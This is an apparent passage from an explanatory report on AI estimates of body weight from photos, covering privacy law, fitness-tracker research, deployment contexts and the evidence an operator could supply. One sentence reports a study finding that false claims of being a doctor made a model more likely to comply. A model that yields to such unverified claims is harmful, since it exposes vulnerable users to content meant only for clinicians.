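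American law depends more on who holds the data. HIPAA, the main federal health-privacy law, applies to health plans, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle data for them. It protects a photo in a clinic's records, but generally not a copy the patient uploads to a consumer chatbot.

Illinois has a strict biometric privacy law, which covers scans of face geometry but explicitly excludes photographs and physical descriptions such as height and weight. A system that maps a face to estimate BMI could therefore fall under the law because of the map, but the law doesn't cover the BMI estimate itself. Washington State's My Health My Data Act probably covers the estimate, because it applies to health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning.

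### The same model in different products

A consumer chatbot usually has the least information about the person asking. It may have no record of their height, age or reason for asking, and nobody follows up if the answer upsets them.

A fitness app built on the same model often has the user's height and a recent weight from a scale, so it has little need to estimate weight. Estimates of shape or body fat may still be useful, and the app can show the user where to stand and compare photos over months. But its users may well include more people who anxiously monitor their bodies.

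The evidence on existing apps is mixed. Among the studies that *Associations Between the Use of Fitness and Diet Tracking Technology* reviews, Wallace found that people who used calorie-tracking apps had clearly more disordered eating, while Simpson found practically no such link for calorie trackers and a weak one for fitness trackers. People with eating disorders may seek out these apps, so a link doesn't show that the apps cause harm. Berry followed people over time and found that more frequent tracking predicted more dietary restraint later the same day, but not the next day.

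In a clinic, staff know who the patient is, can ask for consent and can decide whether the patient should see the estimate. A tool for clinicians that meets the rules for medical devices can therefore give estimates that a chatbot shouldn't. Access should require a verified account, because anyone can type "I'm a doctor" into a chat. Pucci and colleagues found that false claims of professional authority made Qwen, one of their models, substantially more likely to comply.

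### Evidence an operator could provide

An operator is a company that builds a product on someone else's model. Suppose the model's maker has it withhold weight estimates by default, and an operator wants to switch them on. The maker could reasonably require evidence of these things first:

- Accuracy: how large the errors are on photos like those its users take, and whether estimates run too high or too low for very thin people, very heavy people and other groups.
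- Users: what share of the people who ask have signs of an eating disorder or BDD, based on an anonymous survey.
- Detection: how many vulnerable people the product recognises from a first message and in longer chats, and how many healthy people it wrongly flags.
- Other people's photos: how the product obtains consent, keeps out pictures of children and blocks bulk requests.
- Effects: whether users who get an estimate feel worse or check again more often than users who, by random assignment, get a reply without one.

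Detection needs the largest survey. To show that a detector catches 80% of vulnerable people, give or take five percentage points, an operator needs about 250 vulnerable people in its test:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 250) ≈ 0.05

If 5% of the people who ask for estimates are vulnerable, a company would have to survey about 5,000 of them to find 250 who are vulnerable. A large chatbot company could do this easily. The maker of a small fitness app probably couldn't, but it would lose little by leaving weight estimates out, because its users can type in the number from their scale.
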